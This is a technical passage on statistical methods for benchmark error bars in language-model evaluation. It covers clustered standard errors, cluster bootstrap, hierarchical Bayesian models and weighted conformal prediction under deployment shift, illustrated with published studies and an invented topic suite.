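Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors with and without a correction for clustering, using results from Anthropic's models. The corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one for DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has each mathematics question in ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage. Under the design effect formula, these ratios correspond to within-cluster correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the benchmarks differ in how similar results are within a cluster as well as in cluster size.

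In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by engineers, or about 44 per rule. Using an estimated correlation of 0.896 within rules, they calculate that clustering widens the 95% interval for a model with 75% accuracy from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. The 7.5 looks too large, because with a correlation near 0.9 a model would get all or none of the questions right for nearly every rule, and its accuracy per rule would have a standard deviation of about 41 points. The measured standard deviation averages 22 points, which fits a correlation of about 0.25, a design effect of about 12 and a half-width of about 4.1 points. The intervals that De Silva and colleagues calculated directly from the accuracies per rule have an average half-width of 4.14 points, against 1.28 for intervals that treat the questions as independent.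 The 0.896 estimate may describe the average over a rule's questions rather than a single question.

Clustering had a milder effect in Lit2Test, a benchmark of research ideas. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, gave four models 200 sets of four papers and asked for one testable proposal per set. A judge model compared the six pairs of proposals in each set. Treating each set as a cluster made the confidence intervals for the models' strengths 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. The smallest gap between neighbours in the ranking was 0.52 on the strength scale, much larger than the roughly 0.13 that the original intervals extended on either side.

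Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found very different correlations in two benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic produces many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing details such as the numbers, and the correlation between variants of the same problem was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, where the clusters are 12 software repositories, the median correlation was 0.034, and it fell to 0.012 after adjusting for task difficulty. Part of the difference arises because each GSM-Symbolic result was an average over 16 attempts, which removes most of the prediction noise and so raises the correlation, while SWE-bench had one attempt per task.

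Grouping by broad subject usually matters less. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), clustering by 57 subjects raised the standard error of the top model's score only from 0.00402 to 0.00414, but that score averages several benchmarks and the correction applied to just one of them. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined differences between two models on MMLU-Pro, which has about 860 questions in each of 14 subjects. For one pair, the correlation within subjects was only 0.0002, but the clusters were so large that the design effect still reached 1.19. With only 14 subjects, that estimate is imprecise (90% interval 1.00 to 1.64).

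| Evaluation | Cluster | Items per cluster | Interval width relative to independent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Passage | 16 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Question in ten languages | 10 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Passage | 3.3 | 1.10 |
| DiagnosticIQ | Rule | 44 | 3.2 |
| Lit2Test | Set of papers | 6 | 1.11 to 1.27 |
| MMLU-Pro, one pair of models | Subject | 860 | 1.09 |

Many benchmarks have no cluster labels. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) looked for clusters in the wording of the prompts instead. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and calculated the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for tight clusters. Across 15 benchmarks and benchmark subsets, it ranged from 0.61 for one set of copyright prompts to 0.90 for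 world history questions. This is evidence that similar prompts are common, but it does not measure the correlation between results. A model may well get one of two similar questions right and the other wrong, so a Hopkins statistic cannot be converted into a design effect.

The right clusters for a correction are the groups that would change if someone built the benchmark again. A large correlation within a grouping is not enough to justify a correction. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of competition problems, into 35 cells by subject and difficulty. When each test drew whole cells, treating the cells as clusters predicted a standard deviation 3.14 times the one for a fixed mix of cells, and the measured ratio was 2.87. But when every test had the same mix, the ordinary 95% interval had 99% coverage without any correction.

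### Clustered standard errors

The most common correction needs no separate estimate of ρ. Miller gives this formula, where sᵢ꜀ is the result on item i of cluster c, s̄ is the overall score, n is the number of items and SE is the ordinary standard error:

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ꜀ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄)(sⱼ꜀ − s̄) )

The sum covers every pair of different items in the same cluster, and each term is the product of the two items' deviations from the overall score. If the two results tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error.

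With T clusters of equal size it reduces, almost exactly, to something simpler:

clustered SE = (1/T) × √( Σ꜀ (accuracy in cluster c − s̄)² )

On the suite, the observed accuracies of the 50 topics have a standard deviation of about 16.5 points. Dividing by √50 gives a standard error of 2.33 points, which matches the design-effect calculation. The method effectively treats each topic as a single observation, so results within a topic can depend on each other in any way. It requires independent topics, correct topic labels and enough topics for a normal approximation.

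With few clusters the interval is too narrow, for two reasons. The deviations are measured from the average of the same few clusters, which makes them too small, and the normal multiplier of 1.645 does not account for the uncertainty in the standard error itself. With five topics whose accuracies follow a normal distribution, a nominal 90% interval covers about 78% of the time. This simple case can be corrected by dividing by T(T − 1) instead of T² under the square root and taking the multiplier from the t distribution, which is 2.13 for five topics. For 50 topics the multiplier is 1.68, and the two changes together increase the half-width from 3.8 to 3.9 points. Econometricians have developed corrections for more complicated cases, but as Qiu notes, these still rely on the clusters in the sample. With a single cluster, the clustered standard error is zero because the cluster's average is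 the overall score.

Small tests have a separate problem. If a model gets all 20 items on a test right, the ordinary and clustered standard errors are both zero, so the interval is the single point 100%.

### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data and seeing how much the result changes. The ordinary version draws single items. The cluster version, which Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides in a software library of that name, draws whole clusters:

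1. Draw 50 topics at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the items of each topic drawn, and compute the score.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. For a 90% interval, report the 5th and 95th percentiles of these scores.

For a plain average with many clusters, resampling whole clusters gives nearly the same interval as the clustered standard error, but it also works for results with no simple formula, such as Elo ratings or the model strengths in Lit2Test. The choice of what to resample can change a conclusion. De Silva and colleagues computed Elo ratings with a bootstrap that drew single questions, and concluded that the leading model had a small but statistically distinguishable advantage over its two nearest rivals, although its interval (1711 to 1742) slightly overlaps the runner-up's (1684 to 1714). When they compared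 the top two models by accuracy, with each rule as one observation, the p-value was 0.51, which is no evidence of a difference.

The cluster bootstrap assumes, like the clustered standard error, that the clusters are independent draws from a population of clusters, and it also fails if there are few of them. Qiu tested it by drawing 100 GSM-Symbolic problems many times, always with the same mix of difficulty levels but from fewer and fewer templates. All the intervals had a target coverage of 95%:

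| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, independent items | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the cluster bootstrap's coverage fell from 91% when the tasks came from eight repositories to 53% when they came from two. With one repository, coverage was zero because every resample contained the same tasks.

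How much clusters differ cannot be estimated reliably from so few of them, so the estimate has to come from other data. Qiu estimated ρ from other problems, or from earlier systems' results on the same tasks, and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on both benchmarks for the average success rate of single attempts. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage was still only 76% with ten templates. The correlation also varies between systems. Across the submissions to SWE-bench Verified, 90% of the correlations lay between 0.007 and 0.073, so a typical value can be several times too high or too low for a particular system.

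### The Bayesian hierarchical model

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against the normal approximation (the CLT of the title is the central limit theorem) for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For clustered items they recommend a hierarchical model, in which each topic has its own accuracy and all the topic accuracies come from one distribution:

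- The overall accuracy θ has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and a second parameter d has an exponential prior with mean 1.
- The accuracy θₜ of topic t follows a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), which has mean θ.
- Each item of topic t comes out right with probability θₜ, independently of the others.

The larger d is, the closer each topic's accuracy tends to be to θ. The correlation within a topic is 1/(d + 1), so the suite's value of 0.1 corresponds to d = 9. To fit the model, Bowyer and colleagues draw many pairs of θ and d from the prior, weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of right answers in each topic, and take percentiles of the weighted values of θ.

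Bowyer and colleagues compared methods on simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Even for independent items, the normal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 items. Of the methods tried on small samples of clustered items, including the ordinary and clustered normal intervals, only the hierarchical model had the right coverage. This comparison favored the hierarchical model because the simulated data came from the same model and prior. When the data were simulated from other priors, Bayesian coverage was no longer exact but generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal approximation.

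Their prior would be a poor fit for the invented suite. It puts the median correlation within a topic at 0.59 and gives a correlation of 0.1 or less a probability of about one in 8,000. Data from fifty topics would outweigh much of the prior's influence, but the estimated correlation would still be too high and the interval too wide. The mismatch would affect the fitting method more, because only about one of 10,000 draws from the prior would have a correlation as low as 0.1. An evaluator should therefore choose a prior that allows for weak clustering. With only a few topics, the choice of prior largely determines the interval's width.

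The beta distribution is also useful for rare failures, where the effective sample size can mislead. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and a test has 520 prompts in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1. If the prompts were independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers would be 0.5%. Replacing 520 with the effective sample size of 274 gives 6.4%, but the beta model gives 2.6%. Kaur therefore calls the substitution only a heuristic and recommends modeling the dependence directly. By either calculation, seeing no harmful answers is weaker evidence of safety when the prompts are clustered.

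Llewellyn and colleagues extend the Bayesian approach to benchmarks without cluster labels by inferring the clusters from embeddings. They assume that a model has the same chance of success on every prompt in a cluster, and they weight the clusters equally, so their score estimates a different quantity from the usual average over prompts. On one set of attack prompts, the ordinary interval for a small model's success rate was 22% to 40%, while theirs was 24% to 28%. Correcting for dependence normally widens an interval, but theirs is narrower because it reflects only uncertainty about the success rates in the clusters at hand, which they measured with 25 runs per prompt. It omits the variation that would come from drawing new clusters, so it is not a suitable error bar for a wider population of attacks.

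### Dependence without loss of exchangeability

If an evaluator shuffles the items from all 50 topics into one pool before choosing the calibration set, the items are exchangeable, and marginal coverage is at least 90% however strongly results within topics are correlated. Shuffling does not improve the confidence interval for the population mean, because reordering items from the same 50 topics adds no information.

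Realized coverage is also unaffected as long as later items are random draws from the same pool. The rank argument for batches implies that the number of later items covered has the same distribution for all exchangeable values without ties, whether or not they are correlated. The number covered varies more when items arrive topic by topic. Say a user picks one of the 50 topics at random and asks 20 new questions about it. Each question taken alone is a random draw from the pool and has a 90% chance of being covered. But if coverage of two questions in the same topic has a correlation of 0.1, the share covered has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for independent questions.

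An unlucky choice of calibration topics has a similar effect. If the 50 topics are a sample from a larger population, realized coverage over that population has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, rather than the 0.9 points that 1,000 independent items would give.

Exchangeability fails for an item from a new topic because calibration items share topics with one another, but the new item shares a topic with none of them. Swapping it with a calibration item therefore changes the joint distribution. In an extreme case, five calibration topics have 20 items each, and all items in a topic have the same nonconformity value. For 90% coverage, the conformal rule takes the 91st smallest of the 100 values, which is the largest of the five topic values. A new topic drawn from the same population exceeds it with probability 1/6, so coverage is only 83%. Sampling many topics keeps this loss small.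 With 50 such topics, the rule takes the 46th smallest topic value, and coverage is 46/51, or 90.2%.

The loss can be much larger if the predictor uses earlier results from the old topics. Suppose the evaluator forecasts the model's accuracy on 20 further items of a topic from its accuracy on the first 20. For the suite's topics, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 13 points, so with a large calibration set the 90% interval extends about 21 points either side. A new topic has no earlier results, so the best forecast is the overall score of 75%. The error then has a standard deviation of 16.5 points, and an interval of the same width contains the observed accuracy only about 80% of the time. Calibrating on more old topics does not help, because forecast errors on old topics are typically smaller than those on new ones.

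A random split can hide this problem when it puts items from one source on both sides. Qiu divided the GSM-Symbolic templates at random within each difficulty level, then found that 28 to 37 of the roughly 35 original questions behind the first part also appeared in the second, at another level. Splitting by original question left the results for single attempts unchanged. For 16 attempts with ten templates, coverage of the corrected interval dropped from 80% to 76%, though some of that drop may be because the first part had fewer distinct questions.

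The mean of the next 200 items also depends on where they come from. If they are random draws from the old topics, any luck in the choice of topics affects old and new items alike and cancels from the difference. The half-width is then the same 5.5 points as for independent items, and the exact batch interval of 69.5% to 80.5% remains valid. For new topics, the half-width is

1.645 × √(0.1875 × (2.9/1,000 + D/200))

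where D is the design effect of the new batch.

| Source of the next 200 items | Half-width needed for 90% | Coverage of the ±5.5-point interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same 50 topics, at random | ±5.5 points | 90% |
| 200 new topics, one item each | ±6.3 points | 85% |
| 10 new topics, 20 items each | ±9.4 points | 67% |

The last two rows of the table assume that the new topics are random draws from the same population as the old ones. Under that assumption, an evaluator can restore exchangeability by calibrating on whole topics, as hierarchical conformal prediction does. If someone chose the new topics because they are harder, neither the wider intervals nor calibration on whole topics guarantees 90% coverage.

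## Weighting benchmark items to match deployment

Users rarely ask for the same mix of tasks as a benchmark contains. Suppose ten of the invented suite's 50 topics are about coding and contain 20% of its items, but 60% of requests in deployment are about coding. If the model is weaker at coding, its score of 75% is too high for these users. The coverage of a prediction interval also depends on the mix. Suppose an interval for the model's accuracy on a new topic covers 70% of coding topics and 95% of the others. Its coverage is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90% for the suite's mix, but only 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 95% = 80% for the deployed mix.

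An evaluator who knows both mixes can correct for the difference by giving coding results more weight. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this for conformal prediction, and a weighted average corrects the mean score. Both corrections assume covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of results for any given input stays the same.

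### Likelihood-ratio weights

The weight of an input is its likelihood ratio:

w(x) = frequency of x in deployment / frequency of x in the benchmark

For continuous features, densities replace the frequencies. On the suite, coding gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and everything else gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Weighted conformal prediction then replaces the equal masses of 1/(n + 1) with masses proportional to these weights. For a new case with features x,

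mass on calibration case i = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

mass at infinity = w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

The threshold q is the (1 − α)-quantile of this distribution, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so weights of 6 and 1 would give the same masses as 3 and 0.5.

The mass at infinity now depends on the new case. Suppose each calibration case is a whole topic, and there are 10 coding topics with weight 3 each and 40 other topics with weight 0.5 each, for a total weight of 50. A new coding topic adds 3, which puts 3/53, or 5.7%, of the mass at infinity. A new topic of another kind puts only 0.5/50.5, or 1.0%, there. A 90% interval is finite in both cases, but a 95% interval for a new coding topic is infinite. With equal weights, nine calibration topics are the minimum for a finite 90% interval. With these weights, if two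 of the nine are on coding, a new coding topic puts 3/12.5, or 24%, of the mass at infinity, so its 90% interval is infinite.

In the opening example, weighting raises the threshold because coding topics have the larger errors. The wider interval might cover 85% of coding topics and 97.5% of the others, or 90% of the deployed mix. The guarantee is still marginal, so someone who uses the model only for coding would get 85% coverage.

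### Why weighting restores coverage

If one topic is drawn from the benchmark and one from deployment, the probability that only the deployment topic is about coding is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The probability that only the benchmark topic is about coding is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. So when exactly one of the two topics is about coding, that topic is six times as likely to have come from deployment as from the benchmark, which is the ratio of the weights, 3 to 0.5.

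The general proof extends Barber and Tibshirani's argument about seeing all n + 1 cases without their order. Write p(z) for the probability of case z (an input together with its result) on the benchmark. Under covariate shift, its probability in deployment is w(x)p(z). If case i is the new one, the joint probability of all the cases is

w(xᵢ) × p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(zₙ₊₁)

The long product is the same whichever case is new, so the chance that case i is the new one is proportional to w(xᵢ). The new nonconformity value is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 values with the weighted masses, and it lies at or below their (1 − α)-quantile with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for every collection of cases, so it also holds on average. As with equal masses, setting the new case's value to infinity does not change whether the interval covers.

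Tibshirani and colleagues call the underlying property weighted exchangeability. Cases have it if their joint density is the product of one weight function per case and a function that doesn't depend on their order. Independent cases have it as long as every kind of case that can occur in deployment can also occur in calibration. Some dependent cases have it too. If an evaluator picks one of the suite's 1,000 items with probability proportional to its weight and calibrates on the other 999, the guarantee holds despite the correlation within topics. But the guarantee applies only to items from these 50 topics, as in the unweighted case.

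Without ties, ordinary conformal prediction exceeds its target coverage by at most 1/(n + 1). The weighted version can exceed it by up to the largest single mass, which is 5.7 points when the new case is a coding topic. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026) proves that a rule that randomly includes or excludes outcomes at the threshold has coverage of exactly 1 − α. Li also shows that the weights affect only the threshold. The nonconformity function that gives the shortest sets on average is one over the outcome's conditional density, with or without a shift.

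For new cases from outside the calibration pool, the guarantee has these conditions:

- The calibration cases are independent draws from the benchmark's distribution.
- The evaluator knows the likelihood ratio.
- Every kind of input that occurs in deployment can occur in the benchmark.
- A given input has the same distribution of results in both.
- The deployed mix does not depend on the calibration results.

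*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) highlights the last condition by distinguishing ordinary covariate shift from "feedback" covariate shift, where the new inputs depend on the calibration data. A company creates this feedback when it sends coding requests to whichever model did best on the coding items. An evaluator who does not know how the data have drifted has to fix the weights in advance, as in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022).

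### Fewer effective items

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size because a few cases dominate the result. A standard rule of thumb estimates this size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. This gives 1,000²/(200 × 9 + 800 × 0.25) = 500 for the suite's 1,000 items and 50²/(10 × 9 + 40 × 0.25) = 25 for its 50 topics. Weighting to match deployment therefore halves the effective sample size at both levels.

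Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and drew test cases from the rest in a way that favored certain values of two of the five features. The target was 90%:

| Method | Test cases | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
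| Equal weights | No shift | 90.2% |
| Equal weights | Shifted | 82.2% |
| True weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Estimated weights | Shifted | 91.0% |

Weighting restored average coverage, but coverage varied more from trial to trial than it did without a shift. To find out why, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with the calibration set cut to the effective sample size. Coverage then varied almost as much as it had with weighting, so the smaller effective sample size explains the extra variation.

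### Reweighting the mean score

The same weights can correct the score itself. If the model gets 69% of coding items and 76.5% of other items right, its score on the suite is 75%. Weighted to match the deployed mix, its score is 0.6 × 69% + 0.4 × 76.5% = 72%. The error bar for this number is a confidence interval, which doesn't require a conformal step.

Suppose that in each group the observed topic accuracies have a standard deviation of 16.5 points, as they do on the suite as a whole. The standard error of the reweighted score is then

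√(0.6² × 16.5²/10 + 0.4² × 16.5²/40) = 3.3 points

The 90% interval extends 5.4 points either side, from 66.6% to 77.4%, while the unweighted score's interval extends 3.8 points. If the items were independent, the reweighted half-width would be only 3.2 points, so ignoring the clusters is as misleading after weighting as before. The cost grows with the mismatch between the two mixes:

| Coding share of use | Weights (coding, other) | Effective topics | Half-width of the mean | Mass at infinity, new coding topic |
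|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1, 1 | 50 | 3.8 points | 2.0% |
| 40% | 2, 0.75 | 40 | 4.3 points | 3.8% |
| 60% | 3, 0.5 | 25 | 5.4 points | 5.7% |
| 80% | 4, 0.25 | 15 | 6.9 points | 7.4% |
| 100% | 5, 0 | 10 | 8.6 points | 9.1% |

If a single topic, 2% of the suite, made up 60% of use, the effective number of topics would fall to about 2.8 and the half-width would be 16 points. An evaluator who knows the deployed mix in advance can avoid this loss of precision by building the benchmark to match it. With 30 coding topics and 20 others, no weights are needed and the half-width is again 3.8 points.

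Cheap signals can recover some of the lost precision when grading is expensive. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, assume that an evaluator has reliable grades for a random subset of the items and cheap signals, such as a model judge's ratings, for all of them. Their deployment-weighted score is

weighted mean grade − β × (weighted mean signal on the graded items − weighted mean signal on all items)

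If the judge rates the graded items higher than average, the second term lowers the score to compensate. The judge can be biased, because a constant bias cancels in the difference. The coefficient β affects the precision but not, in large samples, the quantity being estimated. In large samples the error is also approximately normal, and using the signals multiplies its variance by 1 − (1 − π)R², where π is the share of items with reliable grades and R² is the share of the weighted variation in grades that the signals explain. If the suite had reliable grades for 200 items and R² were 0.5, the half-width for independent items would fall from 7.1 to 5.5 points.

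The theorem requires independent items and a known, bounded likelihood ratio. Zhang and colleagues' method did well when they tested it for accuracy at different difficulty levels, question lengths and similar features, but they did not test it on the deployment-weighted score. Clustered items would also need a larger variance than their formula gives.

### Realized coverage with known weights

The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but an evaluator has only one, and coverage with that set can fall below the guaranteed level. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives explicit bounds on this shortfall when the weights are known and bounded and the cases are independent. Earlier bounds depended on the largest weight, while these depend mainly on the average weight over the highest-weighted fraction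 of deployment cases, where that fraction equals the tolerated miss rate (the top 10% of cases for a 10% miss rate).

The older and new bounds can use very different factors. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1.05% of the deployed one. Its weight is therefore about 21, and the older bounds treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. But the subgroup is too rare in deployment to account for all of a 5% miss rate, so the new bound uses a factor of 5.2, the average weight over the most heavily weighted 5% of deployment.

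The distinction makes no difference on the suite. Coding is 60% of use, so the largest weight and the average over the top 10% are both 3. If the 1,000 items were independent, the bound would guarantee realized coverage of at least 85.2% for 95% of calibration sets, compared with 87.4% with equal weights and no shift. To be 95% sure of 90% coverage, an evaluator would have to set the target at about 94%.

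Pournaderi also proves a lower limit on how much a shift makes realized coverage vary, based on the chi-squared divergence between the two mixes. This divergence is the average squared weight on the benchmark minus 1. For any rule that picks a threshold from n calibration cases, there are data for which realized coverage varies about as much as it would with n/(1 + divergence) unweighted cases. The suite's divergence is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.25 − 1 = 1, which gives 500 unweighted cases, the same as the rule of thumb.

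*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the error in realized coverage shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n if and only if this divergence is finite. The divergence is always finite when the weights are based on a fixed list of topics that all appear in the benchmark. It may be infinite when the weights come from continuous features and some inputs are extremely rare in the benchmark. In one such example, the probability of a weight above t falls roughly as t to the power −1.5, and the error shrinks only as n to the power −1/3, so halving it takes eight times as many cases instead of four.

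The variation also depends on where the misses occur. Under the second paper's formula, with 1,000 independent items and the suite's weights, realized coverage has a standard deviation of 1.3 points if the interval misses equally often in both groups, 1.6 if all the misses are on coding items, and 0.8 if none are. With 50 topics as the calibration cases and equally frequent misses in both groups, the standard deviation is about 6 points, compared with about 4 for equal weights. A nominal 90% interval for a new topic could therefore easily have realized coverage of 84%.

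### Estimated weights

Evaluators normally have to estimate the deployed mix. A common method pools benchmark and deployment inputs, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and weights each input by the odds that it comes from deployment. This doesn't require graded deployment results. In the wing-noise test, both logistic regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) gave weights that kept average coverage at 91.0%, but the random forest's intervals were more variable and sometimes much longer. For about 2% of the cases, the forest's estimated probability of coming from the shifted set was exactly 1. This would have made their weights infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probabilities at 0.99.

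Estimated weights can work better than the true ones. Suppose a random calibration set has 22% coding items instead of the expected 20%. The true weights of 3 and 0.5 then give coding 62.9% of the total weight instead of the intended 60%. Weights estimated from the calibration set, 60/22 and 40/78, give it exactly 60%. The second Pournaderi paper proves that estimating the weights can reduce the variance of realized coverage when the ratio is fitted with a parametric model, such as logistic regression, and the calibration inputs are among the data used to fit it. A bootstrap must then re-estimate the weights in every resample, because keeping them fixed gives the wrong variance.

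When the estimated mix is wrong, the damage depends on how much the interval's miss rate differs between kinds of input. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, prove a bound for finite samples in which the main error is a product:

error in coverage ≤ Δw × Δs + change in results for the same input + sampling error

Δw is the average absolute error of the weights on the benchmark, and Δs is half the largest difference in miss rate between any two kinds of input. Suppose coding makes up 20% of the benchmark and 60% of real use, but an evaluator believes it is 50% of use. The evaluator then gives coding items a weight of 2.5 instead of 3 and other items a weight of 0.625 instead of 0.5, so Δw is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2. If the interval misses 15% of coding cases and 5% of others, Δs is 0.05, and the product of Δw and Δs is 1 percentage point. A direct calculation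 gives the same result, since the evaluator expects a miss rate of 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% = 10% and the true rate is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 11%. An older bound by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès, which uses only the error of the weights, would allow a loss of 10 points.

An evaluator can therefore protect coverage by estimating the weights well or by choosing a nonconformity function whose values have about the same distribution for every kind of input. One such function divides the error by a good estimate of each topic's difficulty.

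Lou and Luo require that the weights come from data separate from the calibration set, because their bound holds at every sample size and treats the weights as fixed. Pournaderi's result seems to conflict with this requirement, but it is a large-sample approximation that accounts for the weights' dependence on the calibration data. Both results assume independent calibration cases, so neither applies directly to 1,000 items clustered in 50 topics. A large-sample approximation based on 50 topics is also rough.

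### Tests across subpopulations and subjects

The most direct tests of reweighting change the proportions of known groups. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) divided part of ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, into 26 domains of three classes each, then built 100 test sets with very uneven mixes of domains. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below the 95% coverage target on some test sets. A cautious method that calibrated for the hardest domain always reached the target but far exceeded it.

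Their own methods train a classifier to recognize an image's domain. One sets a separate threshold for each image, weighting each domain's calibration cases by the probability that the image belongs to that domain. Another averages these probabilities over the whole test set and uses a single threshold. Both kept coverage near 95% on all 100 test sets and came close to the results of a version given the true mix of domains.

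Wang, Bakman and colleagues prove coverage for the image-by-image method if the domain classifier is as good as possible, or at least well calibrated in every test environment. Their proof also assumes, though the theorem does not state it, that nonconformity values within a domain are unrelated to the classifier's output. If images whose domain is ambiguous also tend to have large errors, coverage can fall short even with the best possible classifier. Averaging the classifier's output over the test set avoids this problem, because the average estimates only the mix of domains. When the domains are unknown, the researchers weight by embedding similarity instead. This method has no coverage guarantee, but it made a hallucination detector's recall steadier across mixtures of trivia and mathematics questions.

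These tests satisfy most of the conditions by construction, because every test domain is in the calibration set and the calibration and test images from each domain come from the same source. Moving from one subject to another is harder. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on one discipline of MMLU-Pro and tests on another, for many pairs of disciplines and five language models. It compares two ways of scoring candidate answers. An existing method, SConU-Pro, uses statistics of the model's output. The paper's new method combines how often an answer appears among 50 sampled responses with a measure of how much the question reduces the uncertainty in the model's internal layers.

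The average miss rate across disciplines was 14.4% for SConU-Pro and 11.9% for the new method, which also produced smaller sets, averaging 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. On MMLU-Pro without a change of discipline, the new method missed 8.7% at a target of 10%. The table of cross-discipline results does not state the target. If it was also 10%, both methods exceeded it modestly on average. The table is therefore better evidence of how the methods compare than of how far either fell short. Some pairs may also have much higher miss rates than the average.

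Likelihood-ratio weighting could not have fixed those intervals. If calibration uses only law questions and deployment has only physics questions, physics questions have probability zero in the benchmark, so their likelihood ratio is infinite. The evaluator has to rely on Lou and Luo's other factor, a nonconformity function that behaves similarly in both subjects. The better results with internal signals suggest that this can help, but Wang, Kuang and colleagues do not claim that it restores the guarantee.

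### The conditions in real deployments

Some deployed requests will be unlike any benchmark item. Suppose 10% of use is questions about screenshots and the suite is all text. An interval with 90% coverage on the other requests guarantees only 0.9 × 90% = 81% coverage overall. If the reweighted score of 72% applies to those other requests, accuracy over all requests could be anywhere from 64.8% to 74.8%, before adding sampling error. Reweighting cannot narrow this range, so the evaluator can either report it or restrict the claim to the kinds of request that the suite covers.

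*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why users may meet a model's weak spots more often than an average over those spots suggests. In this economic model, a system is reliable near known points and less reliable in the gaps between them. If gaps of length 2 and 8 alternate, the average gap is 5. But 80% of tasks fall in the long gaps, so the average task lies in a gap of length 6.8. A benchmark that samples all gaps equally therefore understates the risk to users. Weighting can correct this only if the benchmark includes items from the long gaps.

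Deployment can also change the result for the same question. Users may give the model web search, a code interpreter or a long conversation history that the benchmark run did not include. Suppose these tools raise accuracy on coding from 69% to 80% and leave accuracy on other items at 76.5%. True accuracy in deployment is then 78.6%. The reweighted score of 72% is further from this than the unweighted 75%, because it gives more weight to coding results that no longer apply. An evaluator can make the assumption hold again by treating the tools and context as part of the input and running the items in the deployed setup, but it will fail again if the model is changed without notice.

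Ungraded requests cannot reveal this kind of change. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a version of this for model judges that state a probability that an answer is correct. Without assumptions about how correctness depends on the input, there are two deployments that look identical in the ungraded data, and any method of correcting the probabilities has an average calibration error of at least 25 percentage points on one of them. Lou and Luo likewise note that the term for changed results in their bound cannot be estimated from ungraded data.

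Weighting by topic assumes that inputs within each topic have the same distribution in the benchmark and in deployment. As Tibshirani and colleagues point out, the ratio for a complex input then reduces to the ratio for a simple variable, such as its topic. This makes the weights easy to estimate, because the evaluator needs only the share of requests in each topic. But if the suite's coding items are short, self-contained functions and users paste in whole repositories, the coding items are unrepresentative even when coding has the right share. Finer categories, such as coding with and without a repository, make the assumption more accurate, but they also leave fewer items in each category and make the weights more unequal.

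Weighting by the full text of the prompts, which seems to avoid the choice of categories, requires a likelihood ratio in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A classifier can often separate benchmark items from real requests by style alone, so it gives nearly all the weight to a few benchmark items that look like requests, whether or not they are about as difficult. Wang, Kuang and colleagues make the related point that similar wording is often a superficial guide to what makes a model reliable.

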